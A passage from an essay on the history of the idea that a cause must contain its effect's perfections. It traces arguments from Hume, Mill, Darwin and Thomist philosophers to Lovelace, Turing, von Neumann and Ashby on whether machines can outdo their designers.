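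No single step of the noughts and crosses program can play the game, and the program's perfect play is not a sum of many small amounts of perfect play. But Clarke would probably have classed this skill with magnetism, as a name for what certain motions bring about, and he accepted that arrangements of matter could have powers of that sort. So even if his argument succeeds for consciousness, it gives no reason to think that a machine cannot be more skilful than each of its parts, or than the person who assembled them.

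### Hume: "Any thing may produce any thing"

David Hume thought both sides were trying to settle by reflection a question that only experience can settle. In the section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) called *Of the immateriality of the soul*, he sets out the argument that matter could never cause thought. According to this argument, motion in a circle is only motion in a circle, so it seems absurd that motion in an ellipse should be a moral reflection, or that two triangular particles should produce pleasure by meeting. Hume says that few people have been able to resist the argument, but that nothing is easier to refute.

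Hume's refutation uses a lever with a pound weight at each end. Nothing in the weights themselves shows that their distances from the centre affect whether the lever moves. We know this because we have seen levers. So if "it is only a position of bodies" proves that matter cannot produce thought, it also proves that matter cannot produce motion. Hume adds that we have experience of matter affecting thought too, since everyone notices that bodily changes affect their thoughts and feelings. He concludes that motion can and does cause thought.

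Hume states the general claim in another section, *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*: "Any thing may produce any thing." He means that we can't rule out any cause before looking. In his later *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748, reproduced on Hume Texts Online), he says that as far as we can tell by reason alone, a falling pebble might put out the sun, or a man's wish might steer the planets. We know from experience that they don't. In a note to the passage, he says that on this view "nothing comes from nothing" is no longer a maxim.

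He also answered Clarke's claim that an uncaused perfection would have nothing as its cause. Someone who says that a thing has no cause is not saying that it has a cause called "nothing". Clarke's argument works only if everything must have a cause, which is what Clarke was trying to prove.

In place of the causal adequacy principle, Hume offered eight rules for finding causes from experience, and these preserve what was useful in it. Under the eighth rule, if a thing exists for some time in its full state without producing an effect, it is not the sole cause of that effect, and something else must be assisting. For example, the meat in Redi's covered jars produced no maggots, so meat alone was not enough. Hume can therefore infer a missing cause just as Descartes did, but his inference starts from an experimental result that could have been different.

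Under Hume's seventh rule, if an effect grows and shrinks with its cause, we may conclude that parts of the effect depend on parts of the cause. Someone might apply this to ingenuity, since better engineers generally build better machines. But Hume warns against extending a pattern seen in only a few trials, because more warmth, for example, gives more pleasure only until it begins to hurt.

A defender of the principle can object that Hume moves too quickly from what we can imagine to what is possible. Elizabeth Anscombe raised a similar objection in 1974 to his claim that a thing could begin to exist without a cause. We can picture a rabbit appearing from nowhere and title the picture "rabbit beginning to exist without a cause", but that doesn't show that a rabbit could begin to exist that way. The same applies to the pebble and the sun. This objection seems right, and it means Hume has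 not shown that anything *could* cause anything. But Descartes claimed that careful thought alone makes the principle evident, so Hume only had to show that careful thought leaves the matter open. Anyone who wants to restore the principle must now find a contradiction in denying it or produce evidence for it.

The evidence in Hume's day supported a narrower claim. A mill could already do far more work than the miller who built it, but no machine had out-reasoned its maker. Someone who trusted only experience had decent grounds to expect this to continue, but no grounds to call a machine that out-reasoned its maker impossible. After Hume, the principle survives roughly as a generalization from past cases, which is stronger the more numerous and varied they are and can be corrected by the next one.

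Hume returned to the subject in the *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779 (available at Hume Texts Online). Demea, the most orthodox of the speakers, asks how order can come from anything that does not perceive the order it bestows. Philo, the sceptic, replies that a tree gives order to the tree that grows from its seed without knowing it, that animals do the same for their young, and that such cases are more common than cases of design. He adds that we see reason arise from generation (that is, from birth and growth) every day, but never see generation arise from reason. He says that insisting all this order ultimately comes from a designer assumes what has to be proved.

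A follower of Aquinas would point out that human children get their reason from parents who already have it. The parents do contain reason formally, as the principle demands, but they do not use it to build the child's brain. A couple who do not know what a brain is for can still produce a child with a good one, sometimes better than either of their own.

Philo's observation that reason has only ever arisen from generation also gave a reader in 1779 some grounds to doubt that it would ever arise in a workshop. But Philo says he has only a "faint shadow of experience" to support him, and he offers it as a reason to prefer one guess about the universe to another. His opponent Cleanthes, who believes in a designer, admits that he can't answer on the spot and appeals to common sense.

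### Mill on likeness and nobility

John Stuart Mill treated the principle as a bad habit of thought. Book V of his *System of Logic* (1843), in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume VIII* (1974), catalogues fallacies, including the belief that the causes of a thing must resemble it. His clearest examples come from old medicine. Physicians prescribed fox lungs for asthma because foxes have strong lungs, and turmeric for jaundice because both are yellow. Mill thought philosophers made the same mistake when they argued that mind and matter cannot act on each other because the two have nothing in common.

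Many effects do resemble their causes, but the fallacy is to treat this frequent pattern as a requirement. In his chapter on *fallacies of generalization*, reproduced on the Scriptorium website, Mill goes further and argues that experience can never show an effect to be impossible. The fact that nobody has observed something proves at most that no sufficient cause has turned up so far. To conclude that no such cause exists, one would have to know every force in nature. This bears directly on the appeal to experience that Hume left open. A long run of machines duller than their makers is a fact about those machines and the methods people used to build them, and a new method may end the run.

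In "Theism", published in 1874, the year after he died, Mill responded to the argument that only a greater mind could have produced minds. He replied that if minds as such need a greater mind to produce them, then so does the greater mind, and the argument only moves the problem back a step. He also rejected its assumption that no cause can produce anything more precious than itself, pointing out that plants and animals are vastly nobler than the "soil and manure" that feed them.

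Mill's example has the same weakness as Mersenne's. An oak grows from an acorn that came from another oak, so soil is only part of the cause, and the whole cause includes something as noble as the effect. Mill needed a case in which a line of living things improves from one generation to the next. He seems to have known this, because he went on to say that recent thought tended toward the view that the development of higher forms from lower ones is the general rule of nature.

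Later in the same essay, Mill still judged that the way living things fit their circumstances made design by an intelligence more probable than not. Because he relied on evidence and not on a rule about what causes must contain, he could also say what would count against this view. He thought that Darwin's theory, if it proved correct, would greatly weaken the case.

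## Darwin and design without a designer's knowledge

The best-known case for design in Mill's day came from William Paley, an English clergyman. Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802) begins with a walk across a heath. If he found a stone there, he might suppose that it had always been there, but he reasoned that somebody must have designed a watch, because its parts fit together to tell the time. He argued that eyes and joints show the same kind of fit.

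Unlike watches, though, living things reproduce, as Hume's Philo had pointed out. In his second chapter, Paley therefore supposes that the watch contains moulds, lathes and files, with which it makes other watches like itself. He thought this should increase our admiration for the designer, since a watch that makes watches is harder to design than one that only tells the time. He argued that the parent watch makes its offspring only in the sense that a stream grinds corn, and nobody would infer that the stream built the mill. He also thought it would not help to suppose an endless line of earlier watches, because each would have the same unexplained arrangement of parts.

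Paley was right that if every watch is exactly like its parent, copying passes the design on but does not explain it. He didn't consider watches whose copies differ slightly and where only the best timekeepers reproduce. He came close in a later chapter, where he discussed the suggestion that nature had once produced every possible combination of parts and that the unworkable ones had died out. He objected that we would then see unicorns, mermaids and centaurs. This is a fair objection to that theory but not to Darwin's, which does not require every combination to have been tried.

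### How small improvements add up

Charles Darwin read Paley with delight as a student. *On the Origin of Species* (1859) explains the same fit between parts and purposes with three ordinary facts. Offspring differ slightly from their parents and from one another. They can pass some of these differences on to their own offspring. More are born than can survive, so those with a helpful difference tend to leave more descendants, who start with that improvement.

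Darwin thought that an eye could begin as a nerve coated with pigment under a transparent skin, which can tell light from dark. If this patch sinks into a shallow pit, the animal can also tell roughly where the light comes from. A deeper pit with a narrower opening forms a dim image, as a pinhole camera does, and clear tissue that thickens in the opening begins to focus it. In 1994 the Swedish biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger divided this route into changes of one per cent, each of which sharpened vision. They counted 1,829 changes from a flat patch to an eye like a fish's. On cautious assumptions, they estimated this would take fewer than 400,000 generations.

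Keeping each improvement greatly reduces the number of births needed to produce a complex organ. Suppose an organ needs ten separate features, and each has one chance in a thousand of appearing in any newborn animal. The chance that all ten appear together is $(1/1000)^{10} = 10^{-30}$, so it would take about $10^{30}$ births. Now suppose each feature helps a little once the earlier ones are in place, and its carriers replace the rest of the population before the next one appears. Each feature then takes about a thousand births to appear, and all ten take about ten thousand.

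The second figure is too low, because even useful features often die out by bad luck and the survivors need time to spread. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new mutation with a one per cent advantage has only about a two per cent chance of lasting. If it lasts, it takes roughly two thousand generations to spread through a population of ten thousand. Ten features in turn would therefore take around 200 million births, and one-step chance would still need about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as many.

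The calculation depends on each feature being useful when it arrives. If all ten were useless until the last one appeared, selection would not favor the first nine. Darwin accepted this and offered a test of his theory, which Descartes had not done for his principle. Darwin wrote that his theory would break down if anyone could show that a complex organ could not have formed through many slight changes.

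In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins described a program he wrote to illustrate cumulative selection. It starts with 28 random characters, makes copies with occasional errors, keeps the copy most like a line from *Hamlet*, and repeats. One run reached the line in 43 generations, though there are about $10^{40}$ possible strings of that length. But the program contains the line from the start, so a defender of the causal adequacy principle can rightly say that the cause contained the effect formally. Dawkins warned that the example is misleading in this respect, because evolution has no distant target.

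In a lit world, animals that see slightly better often leave more descendants, so eyes can improve over generations without anything in nature storing a picture of the finished eye and comparing animals with it. The laws of optics determine which shapes form a sharp image, but neither the laws nor the light can see. (Whether the surroundings already held the *information* in an eye, as arguments for "conservation of information" imply, depends on how one measures information.) Evolution therefore provides what Mill's example of soil and manure did not, a line of descent in which later members can do what none of the earlier ones could.

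### "Absolute Ignorance" as the maker

One of Darwin's early critics saw this clearly and thought it absurd. Beverley, in *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species* (1867), wrote anonymously, as a graduate of Cambridge. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Robert Mackenzie Beverley* describes him as a poet and controversialist who had also attacked the Church and his old university. He complained that Darwin had made "Absolute Ignorance" the craftsman. To produce a perfect and beautiful machine, on this theory, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". He called this a "strange inversion of reasoning". (Many readers know the passage through Dennett, who calls its author MacKenzie and dates it 1868.)

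*Mr. Darwin's Recent Inductions*, an 1868 review in the *Eclectic Review*, a religious magazine, repeats the line about the machine and adds a comparison with telescopes. The reviewer, who thought Beverley had demolished Darwin, objected that on Darwin's view a mind presided over the making of the telescope but not over the making of the eye, which is the better instrument. The reviewer also cited the biblical question of whether he who made the eye can himself see. The implied answer is yes, which applies the causal adequacy principle to sight, whereas on Darwin's account none of the causes of the first eyes could see.

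Beverley's summary is accurate about knowledge but leaves out the testing. Mutations occur without regard to whether they will help, so "ignorance" is a fair word for them. Mutation alone would be no better than waiting for all ten features to appear at once. Selection adds the testing, because an animal with a worse eye is more likely to starve or be eaten, whether or not anyone knows why the better eye is better.

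Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), accepts Beverley's description but not his outrage. He contrasts a "trickle-down" theory of creation, in which everything comes from something more exalted, with Darwin's "bubble-up" theory. One of his examples is the sieve that the caddis larva, an insect, uses to catch food in running water. It has features much like those of a lobster trap, and for similar reasons. Trap makers can explain those reasons, and one inventor set them out in a patent application. Dennett says that nothing represents the reasons for the sieve, either in the larva's brain or in the process of selection. Nobody had the form of the sieve in mind, whereas Aristotle's builder had the form of the house in his.

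Dennett pairs Darwin with the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described how a machine could calculate by following simple rules for symbols. Until then "computers" were people, many of them women with degrees in mathematics. Dennett adapts Beverley's sentence to say that a perfect computing machine need not know what arithmetic is. For example, a machine can add one to a binary number by starting at the right-hand end. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it finds a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. These rules turn 1011 into 1100, or eleven into twelve, without referring to numbers.

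In *Comment on Schliesser* (2018), Dennett calls Darwin's and Turing's inversions sibling species, but they bear differently on the causal adequacy principle. Turing's machine shows that something can have a skill without understanding it. The skill may still have come from someone who understood it, since whoever writes the rules for adding normally knows how to add. An adding machine alone is therefore no counterexample to the principle. Darwin's theory explains how a skill can arise when no one has it, which makes an eye a much better counterexample.

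Dennett also uses both cases to argue about understanding itself. Our cells are full of proteins that move loads, check copies and join pieces together, and none of them understands anything. He asks why comprehension should be the only ability of living things that can't be made up of uncomprehending parts. This is Collins's argument against Clarke with much better biology, but it doesn't rule out Clarke's reply that the mind is a special case.

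### How Thomists reconcile the principle with evolution

Thomists call the causal adequacy principle the principle of proportionate causality. The Cambridge Blog's *Can the Aristotelian-Thomistic school of thought embrace the evolutionary view of reality* (2023) acknowledges that evolution seems to violate this principle. Most Thomists nevertheless accept evolution, and their first reply is usually that critics compare the effect with only part of its cause.

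In *Aquinas*, Feser gives the example of a red puddle beneath a leaky tap. Water alone would not make a red puddle, so we look for something else, such as spilled soda, blood, or rust in the pipe. Feser says this search takes the principle for granted. He answers the objection from evolution in the same way, arguing that existing genes, a mutation, and the environment together produce a new kind of organism, though none of them would have been enough alone.

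The puddle illustrates how we look for missing causes, but the comparison with evolution is weaker than it seems. The rust was red before it reached the floor, so finding the rust means finding the redness. But the genes, mutation and surroundings of an animal can together lead to sight in its descendants even though none of them contains sight. Feser can allow for this because his version of the principle says that a cause may have a feature formally, eminently or *virtually*. But Pruss, who is sympathetic to the principle, objects that having a feature virtually just means having the power to produce it. This makes the principle trivial, as Bennett said of Descartes's account of "eminently".

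Tabaczek, a Dominican friar, gives a more detailed account in *What Do God and Creatures Really Do in an Evolutionary Change* (2019). He relies on Aristotle's distinction between matter and form. "Primary matter" means a bare potential to be one kind of thing or another, not atoms, and a "substantial form" makes something the kind of thing it is. Over many generations, mutations and natural selection change the DNA of a species. Eventually an egg and a sperm join whose matter suits a new form rather than the old one, and an organism of a new species begins to exist. Tabaczek says that this new form comes out of the potentiality of matter. He allows that the exact moment when the new species begins may be impossible to observe.

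Aquinas, as we saw, thought that potential alone could not account for an oak, so Tabaczek needs active causes too. The parents are among them, but they also act as instruments, like an axe that does in a lumberjack's hand what it could not do unaided. God is the principal cause. He gives every creature its existence and is the ultimate source of matter and of all forms. Tabaczek follows Aquinas in holding that the whole effect comes from both natural causes and God, in different ways, rather than part from each. *One Long Argument*, Thomistica's review of his later work, calls this combination a "total cause" or "causal matrix".

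Not all of Aquinas's followers accept this. Michael Chaberek, a priest who supports intelligent design, argues that a lower being cannot give rise to a higher one. He allows new species to descend only from "natural species" that God produced directly. An essay in Public Discourse replies that Aquinas knew of mules and said that they "existed previously in their causes". This shows that Aquinas could accept a new kind of animal, but not that he could accept a higher one, since a mule is not obviously higher than a horse. Dennis Polis objects more broadly that metaphysics is too abstract to be a basis for criticising evolution.

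Chaberek's version of the principle at least rules out the branches of the tree of life joining beyond his natural species. Fossils and DNA comparisons are strong evidence that they do join. Tabaczek's version fits this evidence, but it would have fitted almost any other pattern of descent. Wherever the branches joined, he could say that matter had the potential for the new forms and that God was the principal cause.

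Natural selection also cannot explain the first things that copied themselves, because it needs such things in order to work. Feser has argued in a recent paper that reproduction is irreducibly *teleological*, meaning that we can't fully explain it without mentioning what it is for. *There Is No Paradox of Evolution* (2025) replies that he has not made his case. The first copier need not have had a greater cause just because selection can't explain it. Chemistry might have produced a very simple one, and how it could have done so is a question for experiment. Paley's watch, with its lathes and files, makes the problem look harder than it need be, because the first copier only had to copy itself.

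### Does the reconciled principle forbid anything?

If God is part of every total cause and has every perfection, no effect can ever exceed its total cause. The principle then rules out a world without God, which is how Aquinas and Descartes wanted to use it. It still allows a creature to produce something better than itself, because God can supply what the creature lacks. Tabaczek can fairly reply that he is explaining what it is for a new kind of thing to come into being, not predicting which kinds will. But we still need observation to learn what a particular cause can produce.

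Pruss tries to find a version of the principle with more content. He admits that the principle has obvious apparent counterexamples, such as a robot that assembles parts at random and happens to build a smarter robot. He suggests that these cases involve only differences of *degree*, since the smarter robot is still a collection of moving parts, just a more sophisticated one. The principle seems more plausible to him for differences of *kind*, as when something conscious comes from something that is not, or something with dignity comes from something without any. He says even this needs refining, because dogs are a different kind of animal from wolves, and nearly everyone agrees that dogs came from wolves. He is considering a weaker principle that would cover only perfections that nobody could understand by understanding lesser ones. He thinks it plausible, but not obvious, that such perfections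 exist.

Human beings are the clearest case in which Thomists still apply a limit. Tabaczek notes that Aquinas believed God creates an immortal soul from nothing whenever a new human being begins to exist, so parents and evolution cannot produce one by themselves. This limit depends on the further claim that the human soul is not material. Someone who accepts both could consistently deny that engineers will ever build a machine with such a soul. But the limit concerns what kind of thing the machine is, not how intelligent it is. Pruss's robot has no soul and is still smarter than the robot that made it.

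## The argument moves to machines, 1843 to 1956

Sixteen years before the *Origin of Species*, Ada Lovelace considered how much of what a computing machine does comes from the people who instruct it. Her example was the Analytical Engine, which the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s and never finished building. It was meant to do arithmetic on columns of numbered wheels, with punched cards specifying the operations. In 1843 Lovelace published her translation of an account of the engine by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea, adding seven notes that were together longer than the account.

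In the last of them, Note G, Lovelace begins by warning readers against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. She wrote that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that "It can do whatever we *know how to order it* to perform." It could follow a mathematical analysis but not anticipate any mathematical truth. Its job was to help people use what they already knew.

People who repeat Lovelace's remark usually insert the word "only", so that the engine can do *only* what we know how to order. She probably meant this, since she had just denied that the engine could originate anything. But this leaves open how much we have to know to give the order.

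### What the instructor has to know

Lovelace's own example in Note G is the Bernoulli numbers, a series of fractions that turns up in many parts of mathematics. She chose a formula that gives each number from the earlier ones:

$$0 = -\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2n-1}{2n+1} + B_1\,\frac{2n}{2} + B_3\,\frac{2n(2n-1)(2n-2)}{2\cdot 3\cdot 4} + \dots + B_{2n-1}$$

Setting $n=1$ gives $B_1 = 1/6$. Using that value with $n=2$ gives $B_3 = -1/30$, and the next round gives $B_5 = 1/42$. She calculated that twenty-five operation cards would be enough to compute any number of terms in the series, because the engine could reuse the same cards with new numbers.

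The first four results are all small fractions, but the tenth is $-174611/330$, or about $-529$. Someone could punch all twenty-five cards correctly without knowing this, and an engine left running would eventually reach numbers that nobody had worked out.

Lovelace knew that the Analytical Engine would follow its instructions, but that the person who wrote them would not always know the results in advance. At the end of the previous note, she discussed about 295 quantities that astronomers had calculated to describe the moon's motion. Their calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of these, and disagreed about whether fourteen were positive or negative. She expected the engine to settle such disagreements. She also thought people could make up formulas at random and get results they would never otherwise have thought of, though she doubted this would be much use.

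Her remark is more convincing as a claim about methods. The engine did not find the formula for the Bernoulli numbers, and nothing in its design would have led it to look for a better one. She did not discuss a machine whose orders include searching for better ones. She also thought that only building the engine and seeing its results would satisfy everyone about whether it could follow mathematical analysis in its whole extent. The Lovelace Test, proposed in 2001, takes its name from her remark about originality.

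### Turing's pupil

Alan Turing was designing a real computer, the ACE, when he took up the question in a lecture in London on 20 February 1947. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* calls it the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Turing agreed that a machine that departs from its instructions has made a mistake. He also agreed that people had so far used computers only for jobs they had thought out in detail, but he asked whether computers always had to be used that way.

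Turing imagined a machine whose instructions allowed it to alter those same instructions when there was good reason. After the machine had run for some time, its instructions might have changed beyond recognition and still be producing useful results, perhaps more efficiently than before. Nobody would have foreseen this progress when the machine started. Turing compared the machine to a pupil who had learned a lot from his master but "had added much more by his own work", and he felt obliged to call such a machine intelligent.

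The comparison is old, since Aristotle's harpist could also outplay his teacher. Turing admitted that letting a machine change its own instructions achieves little by itself, because most changes make a program worse. The machine also needs a way to tell which changes to keep. Turing already had one in mind in 1946, when he wrote to the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby that the ACE could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them" (quoted in Greif, 2018). He added that this would not require altering the machine itself, since with suitable instructions it could act as a model of any other machine.

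Turing asked in the lecture for "fair play" between machines and people. He thought a mathematician's years of training were not unlike putting instructions into a machine, and that even with this training no one person adds very much to human knowledge. If the teacher gets all the credit for what a machine does after training, then teachers should also get all the credit for what mathematicians do.

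Three years later, Turing (1950) answered Lovelace by name. He pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any other digital machine. If any such machine can learn, the engine could have learned too, given the right program. He didn't blame her for missing this, since nothing she had seen encouraged her to expect it.

Turing's best-known reply to Lovelace's objection is that machines often surprised him. This is the weakest part of his case, because he admitted that the surprises came largely from his own hurried calculations, and such surprises don't show that the machine did anything new. His stronger reply was that the objection mistakenly assumes that anyone who knows a fact knows all its consequences at once, which makes working them out seem to have no merit. But a person can know the formula for the Bernoulli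 numbers without knowing their values, and the noughts and crosses programmer knew all the rules and kept losing.

Turing also described a small program he had written for the computer at Manchester. Given one sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to work out from the results what it would return for a number they hadn't tried. It is easy to make a machine unpredictable, but one that outdoes its designer also has to be better at something, and this program had no notable skill.

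### The child machine

Turing proposed improving machines by teaching them. He estimated that a program able to hold a conversation like a person might need about a billion binary digits. Sixty people working at his own rate of about a thousand digits a day would take fifty years to write it, if they discarded none of their work. He thought it would be quicker to write a program resembling a child's mind and then educate it.

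Turing thought nobody would get the child program right the first time, so the experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can see why a machine is failing can often think of a change that will help.

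Part of the education would be rewards, which make the behaviour that led to them more likely to recur, and punishments, which make it less likely. Turing had tried this on one machine and taught it a few things, though he said his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also noticed that if the teacher has no other way of communicating, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing its words, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. Turing therefore wanted other channels too, so that the teacher could tell the machine things.

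Turing expected that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" it. Lovelace's remark looks odd when applied to such a machine, because a teacher who knows how to order it to learn may still not know how to order it to do what it has learned.

Turing explained how a machine can change its rules by learning, even though its designer's rules already describe what it will do in every situation, including after any amount of learning. Those rules stay fixed, and learning changes only a more temporary set. He compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. The machine always follows its designer's fixed rules, as Lovelace said it must, but the temporary rules may come to include much that the designer never knew.

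Turing also recommended giving a learning machine a random element. His example was a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count up from 51 or pick numbers at random. This example favours counting, since the only answer is 81, which counting reaches on the thirty-first try, while random picks would take about 150 on average. But Turing expected that many different ways of behaving would satisfy a learning machine's teacher. A systematic search might then spend a long time in a region with no solutions, while a random search would not get stuck there.

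### Von Neumann and machines that build machines

In a 1948 lecture, John von Neumann asked whether a machine could make another machine as complicated as itself. Istrail and Marcus describe the version published in 1951 as part of the outline of a research programme he never finished.

In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann first explains why a machine seems unable to build another as complicated as itself. If machine A can build machine B, then A must somehow contain a complete description of B, along with the equipment to read the description and carry out the work. So A has everything in B and more, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. This is the causal adequacy principle with "complication" in place of "reality", and it is a better argument than Descartes's because von Neumann specifies what the cause must contain and why. He found it plausible,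 but noted that it conflicts with the most obvious facts about living things, which have offspring as complicated as themselves and have grown more complex over long periods of evolution.

To see what had gone wrong, he imagined a tank in which large numbers of simple parts float about. About a dozen kinds of part would be enough. He then described a machine that could assemble copies of itself from them:

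1. Machine A reads an instruction, itself a chain of parts, and builds whatever the instruction describes.
2. Machine B copies any instruction it receives.
3. Machine C controls the other two. It has A build the machine described, has B copy the instruction, puts the copy inside the new machine, and releases it.
4. Call these three machines together D, and write an instruction $I_D$ that describes D.
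5. Insert $I_D$ into D, and call the result E.

When E runs, A builds a new D, B copies $I_D$, and C puts the copy inside the new D. The result is another E.

Von Neumann uses the instruction in two ways. A carries it out, and B copies it, as someone might photocopy a page without reading it. The instruction therefore has to describe only D, and not itself. Otherwise E would have to contain a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on for ever. Living cells do much the same with DNA, which they both copy and use as a guide for building proteins, though biologists did not work out its structure until 1953.

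If the instruction also describes another machine, F, the system reproduces itself and makes F as well. If a random accident alters the part of the instruction that describes F, the system still reproduces, but from then on it makes a different by-product. Von Neumann compared this to a mutation that an organism survives.

He concluded that complication is probably "degenerative" at low levels, where machines can make only simpler machines. Above some minimum level, machines can reproduce themselves or even construct "higher entities". On this view, the everyday belief generally holds for lathes, looms and blacksmiths' hammers but fails for machines of a kind nobody had yet built.

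He did not say where the threshold lies or how to measure complication, and he called his results crude steps. He also conceded a point that a defender of the principle can use. When a machine builds something more complicated than itself, the extra complication is already in its instructions, which have to be correspondingly large. The total cause therefore includes a full description of the product. But even then the cause contains only a description of the product's abilities, and a plan of a crane can't lift anything. The concession also covers only building from a finished plan. A random change can improve the plan in a way nobody had described beforehand, and selection can preserve the improvement.

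In the discussion after the lecture, von Neumann gave an example of a whole that does better than its parts. Suppose a machine makes one error in every $10^{10}$ operations and has to solve a problem that takes $10^{12}$. It will make about a hundred errors, and its answer will be worthless. Now connect three such machines, have them compare results after every operation, and let any two that agree overrule the third. This fails only if two of them go wrong on the same operation, which happens with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-20}$ each time. Over the whole problem, the chance of failure is about one in 33 million. (The calculation assumes that the machines fail independently and that the device comparing them never does.)

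The lecture also bears on what designers know how to order a machine to do. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved that a network of idealized nerve cells can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously. Von Neumann doubted that such a description is always practical. We easily see that two drawings both show triangles, even when one has curved or broken sides. But a full account of what makes things look alike might be longer than a wiring diagram of the parts of the brain we use to see the likeness. If he was right, people have some skills they cannot write down, and a machine would have to get them in some other way.

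### Ashby's chess player

Ashby, the psychiatrist Turing had written to, helped found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. *Chess*, an index to the journal he kept for decades, lists 1951 entries on how to play "super chess" and on both chess and evolution as "information amplifiers". In 1952 he published "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) records that he spoke about a mechanical chess player at a cybernetics conference that March.

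Ashby asked whether a machine could come to have better criteria of judgment than its designer. He set aside wins by sheer analysis, since a computer might beat its designer just by examining more moves than a person can.

The difference matters because the noughts and crosses program can follow every variation to the end of the game, but no machine can do this in chess. A chess program has to stop somewhere and judge the position it has reached. A simple way to judge it is to add up the pieces, counting a queen as nine, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three, and a pawn as one. Suppose a designer wrongly believes that a knight is worth as much as a rook, and programs the machine accordingly. The program may still beat him because it looks further ahead, but it will be applying his mistaken idea of chess. Ashby wanted to know whether it could discover that the designer was wrong about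 knights. Turing had made a similar point in 1947. He thought it would be easy to write a program that beat an average player, but didn't consider such a win very significant.

Ashby answered that a machine can improve on its designer's judgment if it draws candidates from a random source and selects among them by results. In the chess example, a random device would propose values for the pieces, most of them absurd. The machine would play games with each set of values and keep only the sets that win. The designer doesn't need to say what a knight is worth, or even understand the values the machine keeps.

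In Descartes's terms, the designer is only part of the total cause of the machine's judgment. The total cause also includes the random source, the rules of chess, the opponents and the games played. A defender of the principle who says the total cause already contained the better judgment has to find it somewhere among these. The random source has no judgment, the rules don't specify the value of a knight, and the opponents may be other versions of the same program.

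### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose each test discards half of the candidates that reach it. After one test half are left, after two a quarter, and after ten

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}.$$

Ten tests therefore pick out about one candidate in a thousand, and twenty pick out about one in a million. The person who set the tests does not need to know which candidate will survive, or to have thought of it beforehand.

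The machine still has to generate a good candidate. If one in 1,024 candidates would pass all ten tests and the machine generates 1,024 at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that none will pass. With 5,000 candidates, that chance falls below one per cent.

Testing is also slow, because a bad player can win by luck. It takes about 400 games to tell fairly reliably that a player who wins 55 per cent of the time is better than even. If 1,024 candidates enter and each stage eliminates half, there are 2,046 tests, or more than 800,000 games. Nobody in 1952 could have played that many to determine the value of a knight. Ashby showed that a machine could outplay its designer in principle, but whether one would in practice depended largely on the speed of computers.

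A test can also reject good candidates. Ashby wrote in his journal in 1951 that eliminating wrong moves at chess "may eliminate too much". Rejecting every move that loses the queen will usually improve a machine's play, but it will also prevent the machine from finding a winning queen sacrifice.

### Amplifying intelligence

Ashby generalized the argument in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", published in 1956. A person with a crane can lift far more than his muscles could, and Ashby thought that a person with the right machine could likewise solve problems far beyond his own intelligence. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* defines the idea as increasing "the power of appropriate selection" beyond the intelligence of whoever controls the process. If a programmer writes out every good move, it says, the computer can be no better than the programmer. If the computer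 generates more alternatives, remembers what worked, and decides faster and better than the programmer could, it will come to exceed him. (Even the first half is slightly too strong, since the programmer may get tired and the computer will not.)

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, published the same year, Ashby answered those who thought amplification impossible by pointing to genes, which form a brain that grows up to be better than anything they could have specified in detail. Every clever person is therefore a counterexample, unless the critics think the cleverness was already in the genes.

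In *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961), Ashby said that machines can be as intelligent as we please, but that neither they nor people can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. Turing's remark about rewards and punishments expresses the same point in numbers. A yes-or-no verdict can at most halve the possibilities, so ten verdicts can at most pick out one in 1,024. The chess machine gets this information from its games, and would learn nothing from a random source alone.

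### "But the designer chose the test"

A critic can reply that the machine's success belongs to the designer, who chose the test. If the designer had not decided that winning should count, the machine would have kept good and bad candidates alike.

This is true, and it gives the designer a real share of the credit. But choosing the test took very little knowledge of chess. Anyone who has read the rules can tell who won a game, even someone who plays badly. *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, a newsletter essay on Ashby's argument, says that a designer only has to recognise a solution when he sees one, so everything depends on how well he can tell good from bad. Selection helps only if recognising a solution is easier than producing it, and for many problems it is much easier. For example, most people who couldn't cut a key can still check that it opens a lock.

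The critic could instead say that the test already contains the winning strategy, because the rules of chess determine which strategies win. But, as with noughts and crosses, containing a strategy in this sense does not help anyone to win.

Choosing a test also does not give the designer control over what passes it. If candidates play against only one weak opponent, the survivors may have learned a trick that works only against that opponent. The designer would then have caused a result he neither foresaw nor wanted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the machine only returns what he put in.

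The objection is strongest where no rules determine which result is better. If a machine writes plays and its designer keeps the ones he likes, he cannot select for a quality he is unable to notice. The machine is then limited by the designer's taste, not by his talent as a playwright, and plenty of good critics could never have written the plays they admire. In chess or draughts, he can use the rules of the game to judge the results, as Arthur Samuel would do with a draughts program later in the 1950s, and then his taste doesn't matter either.

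## Game programs that beat their authors, 1959 to 1997

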